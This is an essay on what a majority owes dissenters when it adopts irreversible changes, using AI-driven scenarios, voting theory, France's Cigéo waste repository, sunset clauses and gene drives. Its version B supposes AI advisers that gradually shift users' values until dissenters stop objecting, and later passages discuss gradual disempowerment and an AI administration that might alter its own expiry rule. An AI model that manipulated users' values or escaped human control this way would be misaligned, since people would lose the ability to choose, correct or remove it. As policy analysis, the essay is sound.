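# Opt-out rights and reversibility when a majority backs an irreversible transformation

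## The problem of a lasting change that most people want and some refuse

Opt-out rights and reversibility both protect people who lose a collective decision. An opt-out right lets someone stay in a society without undergoing a change that the rest have chosen, or without helping to carry it out. A decision is reversible if people can later undo it with an amount of money, effort and time they would accept. Democracies rely heavily on reversibility, usually without naming it. For example, a parliament that passes a bad law can repeal it.

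Opt-out rights and reversibility matter most when a majority wants a transformation that nobody could undo. A transformation here means a change to people's minds, bodies, beliefs or institutions that is large enough to alter how everyone lives, and dissenters are the people who reject it. Political philosophers and constitutional lawyers have long argued about what a majority owes dissenters, mostly in connection with religion, language, military service and territory. Advanced AI widens the range of cases because it could make several transformations possible at about the same time, and some of them would influence the opinions people express when they vote.

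### Ten million adults, three transformations

Suppose that in a country of 10 million adults, 8 million endorse a transformation and 2 million reject it. The count is honest, and the dissenters understand the proposal and would regard it as a grave loss. Either side may well be right on the merits.

In version A, the transformation is a brain enhancement, an intervention that raises human abilities beyond what health requires. Clinics offer a single, irreversible procedure that improves memory and concentration. Over ten years, 8 million adults have it, each at a separate appointment. Dissenters can keep their brains unchanged by not going to a clinic, but they will still have to look for work among 8 million people with better memories. Such an effect of other people's adoption on those who refused is called a spillover.

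In Version B, the change happens without an appointment, through AI advisers that nearly everyone consults about money, health, children and politics. Over twenty years, the advisers gradually shift the population's values, say away from loyalty to family and country and toward concern for strangers. The 80% have approved this shift as a goal. Each conversation slightly changes the judgement a person would use to decide whether to keep listening. A dissenter who keeps consulting the adviser may become a supporter, and would then sincerely say that there was nothing to object to.

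Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and human persuaders, including championship debaters, argue for policy positions in text chats with members of the public. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. At the AI's rate, one conversation each would lead 960,000 of the 2 million dissenters to support the change. That number is only an illustration, since the study covered British policy questions rather than people's deepest commitments, and most of the effect wore off. The AI's average effect fell from 12.9 percentage points straight after the chat to 1.9 points five to ten months later. But someone who consults an AI adviser every day would not go months between conversations, and Hackenburg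 and colleagues think the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI.

Asking for an adviser that leaves one's values alone may not help. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that an assistant may instead anchor its user to present values and prevent the experiences through which values normally change. Going without an adviser also has drawbacks. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humans could lose influence over society without any AI seizing power, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect that the more of social life runs through AI, the more a person will lose by staying out. They think some parts of culture may become unreachable without AI, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

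In version C, an AI-run administration replaces the legislature and the courts. It writes the rules, applies them and settles disputes, and no election or appeal can remove it. Kulveit and colleagues fear such an outcome but grant that a state run largely by AI might have less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient services. They also describe a milder form, in which elections continue but matter less because politicians turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, counts a regime as democratic only if people are free to choose and remove their governments. By that test, the country in version C is no longer a democracy, even though 80% of its adults approved the change.

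Present government plans are much more limited than such a change. *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (Irish Times, 2026) describes a cabinet committee paper that recommends using AI to improve services and shorten waiting times. Ministers would remain in charge.

Version C applies to everyone or to no one, so nobody can decline it alone. Two neighbours disputing a wall, for example, need a single court whose ruling binds them both. If one endorses the new administration and the other rejects it, at most one of them can have the court they want.

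### Opt-out, exit, veto and compensation

The majority could offer the 2 million four things. An opt-out exempts dissenters from the change, or from taking part in it, while they stay in the society. Exit means leaving the society or its jurisdiction, alone or as a group. A veto is the power to stop the change for everyone. Compensation lets the change go ahead over the dissenters' objections and pays them for what they lose.

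Legal theory has long distinguished a veto from compensation. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) describes three ways the law can protect an entitlement. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts, as when a private buyer needs a homeowner's consent. The holder therefore has a veto. Under a liability rule, others may take or destroy the entitlement if they pay a price set by the state, even if the holder thinks it is too low, as when a government takes a house by eminent domain. An inalienable entitlement can't be sold even to a willing buyer. An opt-out is also a property rule, but it gives the holder control over only their own brain, while a veto gives them control over 10 million.

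It also matters who holds the entitlement at the start. Calabresi and Melamed observe that a society can free everyone from military service and then pay people to join, or it can require everyone to serve and let each person buy a way out. Either method might fill the same army, but different people pay for it. The country in version A has the same choice. If it made the enhancement compulsory and sold exemptions, a poor dissenter would have the right to opt out but could not afford to use it.

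| What the 2 million get | A: enhancement, person by person | B: advisers shift values | C: AI replaces legislature and courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | Their own brains stay as they are; the job market around them changes | They can stop using the advisers, for as long as they still want to | Very little: perhaps private arbitration among themselves, under laws the administration writes |
| Exit | Life among unenhanced people, if another country will have them | Distance from the advisers, if they go early enough and other countries lack them | A government they can vote out, if one remains and admits them |
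| Veto | 8 million people may not alter their own brains | The programme stops, unless the advisers first persuade the holders to lift the veto | Legislature and courts stay, against the wishes of 8 million |
| Compensation | Money for lost earnings or standing | Money for a loss that the recipients may later cease to see as one | Money, in an amount that the new administration decides |

Medical research sets a stricter standard for opting out than most of these cells can meet. Kane (2026) points out in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* that participants in nearly all studies may withdraw consent at any time. In version A, that right is useless once the surgery is over, so an opt-out can protect people only beforehand. In version B, the right lasts for the full twenty years, but people will use it only if they still want to withdraw.

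Opting out can also mean losing other things a person values. In Kane's example, someone who gives up a smartphone to protect private data also gives up a way of staying in touch with a community. The same goes for leaving a country. Exit is effective only if a person knows about it, can afford it and can survive it, and this is much rarer than exit that no law forbids.

Some opt-outs also protect less than they seem to. Raconteur's *Can we opt out of GenAI* quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who asks what it means to opt out of a technology that other people use to interact with you. In version B, a dissenter who never uses an adviser still deals with a sister, a boss and a child's teacher who use one.

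### Why losing an ordinary vote is easier to bear

Majorities often impose decisions on minorities, and usually nobody demands a veto or leaves the country. In *Democracy in America*, his study of the United States in the 1830s, the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville held that the great advantage of the Americans was being able to "commit faults which they may afterward repair". The losing side in a vote on income tax keeps its members, its newspapers and its right to stand in the next election, so it can campaign, win and repeal the law.

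In *How Democracy Works*, Przeworski imagines that the toss of a coin, possibly a biased one, picks each government. The losers can fight or wait for the next toss. Their choice depends on their chances of winning by force, what they would lose by fighting, how badly they fare under the winners, and their chances at the next toss. They wait if the winners' policies are not too extreme or if their odds at the next toss are good enough. The winners know this, so they have a reason to moderate their policies. A party with a 30% chance at each toss waits a little over three rounds on average, which it may accept. If later wins can't undo the first loss, the party has much less reason to wait.

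On this account, elections keep the peace when something is at stake, but not too much. They stop doing so when a group sees defeat as very harmful and its losses as permanent or at least long-lasting. *How Democracy Works* singles out conflicts over future political power as hard to reverse, and gives the example of labour-market reforms that weaken trade unions and so reduce their chances of influencing policy later. Version C is the extreme case of a defeat that is hard to reverse.

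The sociologist Vobruba (2006), in *The Limits of Legitimation*, reached a similar view from the European Union's difficulties with majority voting. He proposed that an outvoted minority accepts a decision more readily the more clearly it can expect the decision to be reversible. It accepts the decision less readily if it cares far more about the matter than the majority does, or if its members cluster in one territory. In all three versions, the 2 million have little reason to expect reversal. They may also care far more than the majority, and they may or may not live close together. Vobruba argues for these hypotheses about behaviour but does not quantify them.

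Hope of a later win may not fully explain why minorities comply. Novak (2014) notes in *Majority Rule*, a survey of the field, that they also comply after one-off votes, such as national referendums on joining the European Union. She suggests that precedent or conformism may play a part, but regards the question as largely unexplored. The referendums are an imperfect test, because membership was never strictly final and Britain left in 2020. The 2 million might well go along quietly, but that wouldn't settle whether they had accepted the decision. Vobruba, following the sociologist Georg Simmel, distinguishes recognising a decision as one made for the whole society from subjugation, in which a minority gives in only because resistance would be useless.

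These changes differ from ordinary political decisions only in degree. Repealing a tax law doesn't revive a firm it bankrupted, and no later parliament can bring back soldiers who died in a war that an earlier one approved. But ordinary decisions usually leave people able to change course afterward. *Repairable Mistakes*, a Knowledge Problem commentary on Tocqueville, states that errors stay repairable only while the means of repairing them survive. In version A those means survive, and a new parliament can close the clinics, but 8 million people remain enhanced. In version B dissenters may campaign as before, but their audience's values are changing, and their own may be too. Version C abolishes the means of repair.

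### Who decides, who refuses, and what people can still undo

The example raises three questions, one of which is who may decide. Eighty percent is far more than the half that most votes require, but the reasons for letting a majority decide on taxes and roads may not apply to changes to brains, values or the courts. The 2 million could also question how the 80% was reached, particularly in version B, where advisers that gain from a yes may have talked to every voter beforehand.

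Another question is who may refuse, and who loses by the refusal. In version A, a refusal takes nothing directly from the 8 million. In version C, an effective refusal would amount to a veto, unless the dissenters could leave or secede with part of the country.

The change in version A is physically irreversible, and the change in version B may be irreversible because nobody is left who wants the old values back. For version C, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a useful test, under which surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic means of restoring it. A country could in principle let the AI administration run while keeping trained judges, an electoral roll and a fixed date for a binding vote on whether to continue. If those safeguards held, the position of the 2 million would be closer to that of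 people who have lost an election. No similar safeguard is possible after the procedure in version A, so people need protection before it.

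## What a majority's support does and does not justify

The supporters' main argument is that there are 8 million of them. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. The country has to settle the matter in one way for everyone.
2. When people have to settle something together and disagree, each should have an equal say.
3. Majority rule gives each person an equal say, and other rules do not.
4. People who had an equal say and lost must accept the result.
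5. Eight million of the 10 million adults endorse the transformation.

So the 8 million may impose it on the other 2 million.

The example assumes the fifth premise. The others are reasonable enough for a tax or a road, but most of them are harder to defend for a permanent transformation.

### Matters that need a common decision

People can choose individually whether to have the brain enhancement in Version A, so 8 million can book the procedure and 2 million can decline it. A vote to make it compulsory would take that choice away from the 2 million, and a bigger majority wouldn't change that. In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025) defend majorities against most constitutional obstacles, including the US Senate's filibuster, but they too put individual liberties such as bodily autonomy beyond a majority's reach. Bodily autonomy also protects the supporters, since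 dissenters who may refuse an operation can't easily claim a right to forbid it to others.

Version B, in which AI advisers shift people's values, is harder to classify. Pasquino (2011) argues in *The Nature and Limits of the Majority Principle* that majority rule would be a "suicide pact" if the majority that sets tax rates could also determine a person's beliefs and moral preferences. Supporters could answer that nobody is ordering anyone to believe anything, and that schools and newspapers have always changed people's values. That answer would be stronger if nobody had planned the shift, but in version B 80% of adults have adopted it as a goal for everyone.

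The majority's argument is strongest for version C, the AI administration, because only that version clearly needs a common decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter Singer thinks that people who each insist on their own way of arranging a shared life are, in a sense, each claiming to be its dictator. Since these claims can't all succeed, he sees an equal vote as a fair compromise because everyone gives up the same amount.

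### May's theorem

The best-known support for the third premise is a piece of mathematics. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered a group choosing between two options, x and y. Each member's vote counts as 1 for x, −1 for y or 0 for indifference, and a voting rule turns any list of such votes into a win for x, a win for y or a tie. May proved that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

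- Decisiveness: every possible list of votes produces exactly one result.
- Anonymity: the result depends on the votes and not on who cast them.
- Neutrality: neither option has a head start, so if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too.
- Positive responsiveness: if x is tied or ahead and one voter moves toward x while the rest stay put, x wins.

The proof starts with anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side matters. If x and y have equal votes and every voter switches sides, the counts stay the same, so the result must stay the same. Neutrality also requires the result to flip, so it must be a tie. Positive responsiveness means that one more vote for x breaks the tie in x's favor, and further votes for x keep it ahead. So x wins whenever it has more votes than y.

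A two-thirds rule violates neutrality. In the country of 10 million, replacing the courts would take about 6.7 million votes, but keeping them only about 3.3 million. Unanimity also violates neutrality, although it treats voters equally by giving each of them a veto.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron built an argument for equal respect on May's result. He argues that no rule can give one person's view more weight than majority rule does without giving someone else's view less. Novak objects that this holds only if the majority is a majority of everyone entitled to vote. With 100 voters and a quorum of 51, for example, 26 people can pass a proposal that most of the 100 oppose. The 8 million meet Novak's condition because they are 80% of all adults.

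May's theorem is about a single vote. It still holds when the change is permanent, but two of its conditions become less attractive. One is neutrality, which is meant to keep the status quo from having an advantage. Over a series of votes, a permanent change has an advantage because its supporters need to win only once. Suppose the country votes on version C every year, and each year has an independent 10% chance of producing a majority in favour. The probability that the change passes within twenty years is about 88%, even though most people oppose it in a typical year. Steady support of 80% would remove this worry, but one vote can't show that support is steady.

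Anonymity has a different weakness, which is that it gives equal weight to a person who would barely notice the change and one who would lose nearly everything. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2011) considers equal votes inherently just where people have roughly equal stakes in how their society develops. He thinks many modern states qualify, because so much in each citizen's life depends on the same laws, courts and schools. Over hundreds of laws, a person who loses heavily on one may gain on another, but a single permanent decision can't even out in this way. Unequal stakes wouldn't by themselves prove that a vote on version C was unjust, but Christiano's reason for calling it just would no longer apply.

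### A lukewarm majority and a fierce minority

If most people mildly prefer one option and a minority passionately prefers the other, should the majority still win? Political scientists call this the intensity problem, and Robert Dahl made it famous in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). Suppose 8 million people support the change and would each gain one unit of well-being, while 2 million oppose it and would each lose five. The change would win by four to one, even though it would lower total well-being by 2 million units. With a four-to-one split, the majority's choice lowers the total whenever the average opponent's loss is more than four times the average supporter's gain.

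Nobody can measure such units, and people who knew that strong feelings earned extra weight would have a reason to exaggerate. Acclamation, in which the louder side wins, does register intensity, since a hundred people who care can drown out two hundred who don't, as Pasquino points out. But it would also favour people with louder voices. Dahl doubted that a constitution could solve the problem. According to adambrown.info's notes on the book, he found that neither judicial review nor the equal representation of states in the US Senate does so. The Senate gives extra weight to voters in small states whether or not they care about an issue.

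The 2 million can't assume that they are the only ones who care. A supporter of version C may have waited nine years for a court to hear her case. Still, a count of 80% leaves out how strongly people care, which matters more when later votes can't correct the result.

### Groups that lose every time

In his late work, Dahl came to hold that "majority rule is justified only as a means of achieving political equality" (quoted in Democracy Paradox's *Robert Dahl*, 2019). If so, its authority should weaken wherever it stops serving that end. The standard case is persistent minorities, groups that lose vote after vote with no realistic prospect of joining a majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of indigenous peoples within developed societies. The majority may try to treat such a group well but act on its own idea of good treatment, which the group may never share.

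Christiano argues that a society with a persistent minority publicly treats that minority's members as inferiors, because everyone can see that their basic interests always give way. On his view, democracy then loses at least some of its authority over them. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh (2021) goes further, arguing that formally unequal arrangements, such as federalism, are sometimes necessary for real political equality.

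In *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution to the problem of persistent minorities*, Stojanović (2026) defends simple majorities against Abizadeh. He argues that with frequent referendums nobody would lose all the time, because people belong to many groups at once and someone who loses on language may win on pensions.

Losing one vote does not make the 2 million a persistent minority. They may have been winning on taxes and schools for decades. In version A or B, Stojanović's remedy could still work for them on other matters, although in version B the advisers would also influence how people vote on those. But a win on pensions does little to make up for losing a vote on something a person cares about more than everything else on the ballot. In version C there is no legislature and there are no later referendums, so the remedy is no longer available.

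### When losers have to accept the result

There is a good argument for the fourth premise. In Christiano's view, citizens who evade a law because they think it is unjust claim a greater say over shared life than their neighbours have. Citizens have a duty to comply with such a law, but not to agree with it. *Fears of ‘majoritarian tyrannies’ are not antidemocratic but antipopulist*, published in The Loop, says that a minority has no obligation to accept the majority's wisdom.

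Christiano makes this duty conditional. In his view, a vote has authority because it treats people as equals, so it has none if the decision plainly violates the core of their democratic or liberal rights. He thinks a court could rightly overturn a legislature's decision to bar just one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two, and that majority support for the decision would not count as a reason against overturning it. Version C takes the power to remove a government from all 10 million adults, and from children who would have gained it later. Levitsky and Ziblatt also argue that the democratic process itself should be protected from temporary majorities. They cite postcolonial Tanzania, where the party that had led the struggle for independence used its huge parliamentary majority to establish single-party rule.

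A serious objection is that Version C disenfranchises everyone equally, so perhaps it treats nobody as an inferior. John Locke thought a people could choose a monarchy by majority vote, and some philosophers today argue that a community's right to govern itself includes the right to set up undemocratic institutions. The objection has some force if every adult agrees, but with 2 million against, it assumes that some people may give up other people's votes as well as their own. Locke himself held that nobody can consent to arbitrary rule, even over themselves.

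An 80% majority might get its way whatever philosophers conclude. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen described parliamentary government as "counting heads instead of breaking heads", and thought that minorities give in because they know they are outnumbered. In *The Force of Majority Rule*, Vermeule develops this idea to explain why majorities prevail, and treats whether they should as a separate question.

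### What it costs to lose and what it costs to agree

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock consider how a person should choose a voting rule before she knows which side of future votes she will be on. Requiring a larger share of people to agree reduces the harm she can expect from others' decisions, and unanimity reduces it to zero because she can block anything. But bargaining takes longer as the required share rises, and near unanimity each holdout can demand concessions. She should choose the share that minimizes the sum of the expected harm and the burden of bargaining.

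The figures below are invented to show how the calculation works. The permanent change has the same bargaining costs as the road but ten times the expected harm, because nobody can repeal it.

| Share that must agree | A road: harm + bargaining | A permanent change: harm + bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Just over half | 10 + 2 = 12 | 100 + 2 = 102 |
| Three quarters | 4 + 10 = 14 | 40 + 10 = 50 |
| Everyone | 0 + 100 = 100 | 0 + 100 = 100 |

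By Buchanan and Tullock's method, a bare majority is the best rule for the road and three quarters is the best rule for the permanent change, so 80% support would be enough for either. If the permanent change did a hundred times as much harm as the road, unanimity would be the best rule and 80% would fall short. One half therefore has no special standing under this method, which supports stricter rules for permanent changes but doesn't determine how strict they should be.

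It also relies on people not knowing which side they will be on. A member of a small religious community may have known since childhood that she would refuse any alteration of her brain. She would not choose the same rule as someone who might end up on either side.

### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would violate principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To judge whether someone's rejection is reasonable, one compares the burden the principle puts on that person with the burdens the alternatives put on others, taking each person singly rather than adding up gains and losses. Eight million small benefits therefore can't outweigh one very large loss, though numbers may break a tie between objections of similar weight.

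Under the principle that a majority may impose any permanent change it wants, a dissenter in version C would lose, for life, any means of removing those who govern her. Without the change, a supporter would still live with slow courts and some petty corruption. The dissenter's objection looks weightier, so she can reasonably reject the principle.

A supporter in version A can reasonably reject the principle that any minority may block any permanent change, because it would stop her from altering her own brain if strangers disliked what that would do to the job market. The veto is open to challenge even in version C. If the AI administration would prevent many murders, some supporters will die because the old system stayed, and losing a vote doesn't obviously outweigh losing a life.

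A third principle works better for both sides. It lets a majority try the change but requires them to keep it reversible wherever they can do so without giving up most of the benefit. Supporters of version C would still get faster courts and safer streets. They would lose only the guarantee that the arrangement lasts forever, which does not seem to be a grave personal burden. The principle doesn't help in version A, where the procedure can't be undone, but there each person can decide individually.

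### A veto is an imposition too

Supporters have a strong reply. If the 2 million stop version C, 8 million people have to live under courts and a legislature they have rejected. Under every option, some people impose something on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection from Christiano to the idea that citizens should propose only laws that others can reasonably accept. People who hold back for this reason must live in a society that falls short of their standards, and it is unclear why that is less of an imposition than living under laws they reject.

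The present arrangement doesn't rest on everyone's consent either. Hardly anyone alive voted for the constitution they live under, and past majorities or armies imposed much of it on minorities. Delay can also do irreversible harm to some people, such as patients who die waiting for a reform.

Supporters can also find some backing in history. Levitsky and Ziblatt note that protections against majorities have often benefited powerful groups, including American slaveholders. When Britain took away the House of Lords' veto over legislation in 1911, Lord Lansdowne predicted "irreparable injury upon our most cherished institutions". Opponents of wider suffrage had made similar predictions in 1867. If fear of permanent harm were enough to justify a veto, these opponents would have been entitled to block both reforms.

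The reply shows that doing nothing is not always innocent, but not that the two impositions are equal. Supporters who lose this year can ask again next year, while dissenters who lose version C cannot. The reply is strongest where waiting also destroys something, and weakest where waiting only delays a benefit.

### The reversal test

Dissenters may also overrate the present simply because it is the present, an irrational preference that Bostrom and Ord (2006) call status quo bias. In *The Reversal Test*, they describe a study of Californian electricity customers, some with reliable service and some with much less reliable but cheaper service. When offered six combinations of price and reliability, about 60% of the first group preferred what they already had, and only 5.7% wanted the other group's service. About 58% of the second group preferred their own service.

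The reversal test for status quo bias applies to anything that can go up or down. If someone thinks that raising average intelligence would have bad consequences overall, the test is to ask whether lowering it would be good. If they think it would not, they believe the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. That is possible but unlikely, so the burden is on them to explain why it would be true.

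In a second thought experiment from Bostrom and Ord, a poison in the water will lower everyone's intelligence, so people take a permanent enhancement to cancel the damage. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone is about to become cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would add new poison to stop this. Bostrom and Ord argue that the higher level is therefore better, and that taking the enhancement would have been good even without the poison.

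The reversal test challenges dissenters in version A who say that better memories would make the world worse. It challenges fewer dissenters in version B, because someone who dislikes the shift from family loyalty toward concern for strangers may want more loyalty than people have now, and so passes the test. In version C, it isn't clear what quantity one would raise or lower. Bostrom and Ord concede that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best point. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they missed a way for defenders of the status quo to meet the burden it places on them.

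The test has a more basic limit when only one option can be undone. It compares two states of the world, higher and lower intelligence, but a country also has to choose when to act. Suppose a permanent change has a 70% chance of being worth +10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting now is worth 7 − 6 = +1 on average. If ten years of research would reveal which outcome to expect, the country could wait and go ahead only if the change would be beneficial. Waiting would then be worth 7 on average, minus any losses from the delay. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open while learning more its option value. Someone could therefore oppose both a permanent rise and a permanent fall in intelligence today without being biased or believing that the present level is ideal.

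Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. That is correct for a choice between now and never, but in the example the expected gains are larger and waiting is still better, as long as the loss from delay is less than 6. In the poison story, people took the permanent step to escape certain brain damage and had no time to wait. Their later refusal to poison the water is good evidence that more intelligence is better, but it doesn't show whether a country without an emergency should act this year.

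Dissenters who rely on this argument have to say what the country would learn by waiting, and roughly when. The argument supports delay but not a permanent veto, and it weakens with every year that brings no new information.

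## What makes a change irreversible, and what keeping it reversible takes

The argument for waiting applies only if a change is irreversible, which is harder to establish than it sounds. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that everything is irreversible in one sense, because time moves only forward. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. In that sense, a tax law is as irreversible as brain surgery, and so is a decision to postpone either.

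Sunstein suggests placing changes on a continuum instead, according to how difficult or expensive they would be to reverse. People can replant a lost forest with enough money and time, but they can't bring back those killed by air pollution. On this view, permanence makes a harmful change worse but doesn't make a harmless one harmful. Hardly anyone minds losing a wisdom tooth for good, for example. Dissenters therefore have to show both that a change would be a serious loss and that reversing it would be more difficult or expensive than people would accept.

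Whether a change is reversible also depends on what going back is supposed to restore. If the country in the example ran version C, the AI administration, for ten years and then reopened its parliament, people could once again remove their government, but they wouldn't recover the ten years of elections they missed. Repealing an ordinary law achieves about as much, since it doesn't undo the years the law was in force.

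### Four obstacles to going back

The most obvious obstacle is physical. In version A, no surgeon can restore the brain a patient had before the enhancement. Whether the country as a whole can reverse the change depends on whether children inherit it. If they don't, and a later parliament closes the clinics, the last enhanced adults will die after perhaps seventy years, leaving a population with no enhanced people. This doesn't help a dissenter who needs a job in the meantime. A procedure that altered sperm and eggs would be far harder to reverse, because children would keep inheriting the change after the clinics closed.

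Other changes are physically reversible but too expensive to reverse. Sunstein explains that economists call an investment irreversible if its cost is sunk, meaning the investor can't recover it. A company can sell a bond it owns, but it can't get its money back for an advertising campaign. In version C, the sunk costs grow with time. Suppose the old courts employed 2,000 judges and the country can train 100 a year. It can reopen the courts within months if it reverses course while the former judges are still available, but once they have all retired, replacing them will take twenty years.

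*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on national control over AI, describes a smaller case of the same problem. A public service that wants to leave its cloud provider may have to rewrite its applications, move large datasets, replace its identity and monitoring systems, and retrain its staff. The state may keep full legal authority over the service and still have no practical way to switch.

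The obstacle can also be institutional, when the people who could have reversed the change have lost the power to do so. Tran argues that evidence of a mistake has to reach a body with the authority to demand a response and correct the mistake. Version C removes that body, so even if the country kept all 2,000 judges on salary, nobody would have the authority to send them back to work. Conversely, a parliament may be free to abolish the AI administration at any time but have no judges to replace it.

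In version B, in which AI advisers gradually shift people's values, none of these obstacles need exist. Anyone can stop using the advisers, and parliament can ban them, which might cost very little. But each year fewer people want to, so the obstacle is psychological. A weaker form of it probably affects all three versions, because people tend to prefer what they already have, as the electricity customers in Bostrom and Ord's reversal-test paper did. A referendum held ten years after a change therefore tests something different from one held before it. People may want to keep a change because it has turned out well, but it can be hard to tell this apart from habit or the influence of the change itself. Sunstein's *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) counts as irreparable some losses for which outsiders can never know whether a remedy is enough. Version B might produce many such losses.

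Sunstein also describes a second sense of irreversibility, in which nothing else can take the place of what was lost. Someone who mourns an extinct species doesn't value it the way they value money, even if they wouldn't pay an unlimited amount to save it. Dissenters in version B might feel the same about a country where people put their families first. This is a good reason to doubt that compensation would make up for their loss. It is a weak argument for a veto, because Sunstein thinks this sense of irreversibility affects how people should think about a loss but doesn't imply any particular level of precaution.

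### France's reversible nuclear waste repository

A government that promises to keep a change reversible needs a date or event that triggers a review, and someone with the authority to reverse the change. The skills and equipment for going back must still exist, and somebody should have tried the procedure. The people who judge the results should be able to do so independently of the change.

France has put most of this into law for nuclear waste. Its planned repository, Cigéo, would hold about 83,000 cubic metres of highly radioactive waste in clay 500 metres underground, near the village of Bure. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi précisant les modalités de création d’une installation de stockage* (2016), the final text of the law, defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations to continue building and running the repository or to reconsider earlier choices and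 manage the waste differently. Reviews must take place at least every five years. The repository must stay reversible for at least a hundred years, and only a new act of parliament can authorise its permanent closure.

The law also requires operation to begin with a pilot phase, during which every package of waste must remain easy to retrieve and the operator must practise taking packages out. The government must then present a bill that adapts the rules on reversibility. After that, the nuclear safety authority may license full operation only if the repository meets those rules.

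A legal declaration alone would not make the waste retrievable. A June 2026 report from the French parliament's technology assessment office, published by the Sénat, describes what else is needed. The packages must be of standard sizes and strong enough to be handled a century later, with room around each for a machine to grip it. Clay slowly squeezes the tunnels, so their walls have to resist it for more than a hundred years. The robots and the tracks they run on must stay in working order. The packages will also rust, so other robots may have to clean them before they are retrieved.

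One weakness of the guarantee is that retrieval becomes harder as the operator seals the site section by section. Sealing is meant to keep the repository safe without anyone looking after it, whereas an open repository needs monitoring and maintenance. If the state collapsed or lost interest halfway through, an open repository might be more dangerous than a sealed one. The parliamentary office wants Andra, the public agency that would run Cigéo, to study what would happen if people abandoned the site during operation.

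Another weakness is that Andra itself carries out the five-yearly reviews. The commission that ran the public inquiry in 2026 supported the project but asked for stronger parliamentary control over the pilot phase and the reviews, according to Yaktu's *Cigéo reçoit un avis favorable, mais pas encore l’autorisation de création* (2026). The government had not yet authorised construction. The pilot phase will start only around 2050, so the first retrieval tests in the working repository are about 25 years away.

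People also disagree about what would justify retrieval. When parliament debated the law in 2016, Senator Ronan Dantec warned that its definition of reversibility might be vague. Andra has since argued that retrieving waste must bring some advantage over leaving it where it is. The parliamentary office admits that some people will find this requirement contrary to the spirit of the law. A generation that simply disagreed with its predecessors might have to prove that it had a better plan before it could retrieve the waste.

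Cigéo is difficult, but it is an easier case than version B because buried waste doesn't affect what people think about burying waste. It is also easier than version C because the repository doesn't replace the parliament that decides whether to close it.

### Changes that end unless someone renews them

The French law keeps a decision open until parliament acts to close it. A sunset clause is stricter, because the change itself ends on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Supporters then have to win another majority to keep the change.

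In practice, legislators often renew temporary laws. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, it set 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It extended the other two several times before they lapsed in March 2020. France legalised abortion in 1975 for a trial period of five years and made the law permanent in 1979. But the American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, which Congress passed in 1994 for ten years, expired on schedule in 2004.

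Legislators may renew a law because it works, so frequent renewal doesn't prove that sunset clauses fail. The French trial probably reassured some people who would have voted against a permanent law. But a sunset clause gives people a real choice only if they can manage without the law when it expires. Gun manufacturers could resume making the banned weapons almost immediately. If the law behind version C expired after fifteen years and the country had no other courts, voters would have to choose between the AI administration and no courts, and many of the 2 million dissenters would probably vote to renew.

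Biologists have proposed something like a sunset clause for genetic changes in wild animals. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit it instead of the usual half. A small release could in principle spread a gene through an entire species. In 2019, Charleston Noble, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues described a self-limiting alternative, the daisy-chain drive. It divides the drive into several elements, here called C, B and A. A is the gene that the biologists want to spread. B causes A to be copied, and C causes B to be copied, but nothing causes C to be copied.

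Element C therefore passes to only half of a carrier's offspring. If the carriers keep mating with wild animals, a quarter of the next generation will have it, and after ten generations about one in a thousand will. As C becomes rare, B loses its advantage, and soon afterwards A does too. The drive stops without anyone recapturing the animals or giving an order. Biologists who want it to continue have to release more animals.

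Element A stops spreading, but it may remain in the population for a long time if it doesn't harm the animals. A rare rearrangement of the DNA could also let one of the elements copy itself, which would turn a limited drive into an unlimited one. Noble and colleagues tried to make this less likely by using elements with very different DNA sequences.

In version C, a country could apply the same principle by requiring the AI administration to get a new authorisation every year from a body of people it doesn't appoint. Without that authorisation, its rulings would lose legal force. This would be safer than relying on someone to switch the administration off, because its authority would end if nobody acted. But an expiry mechanism doesn't preserve any human judges, and it works only if the administration can't alter it.

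### How quickly skills fade

Some of the best evidence on whether people lose skills that they leave to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021 but still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

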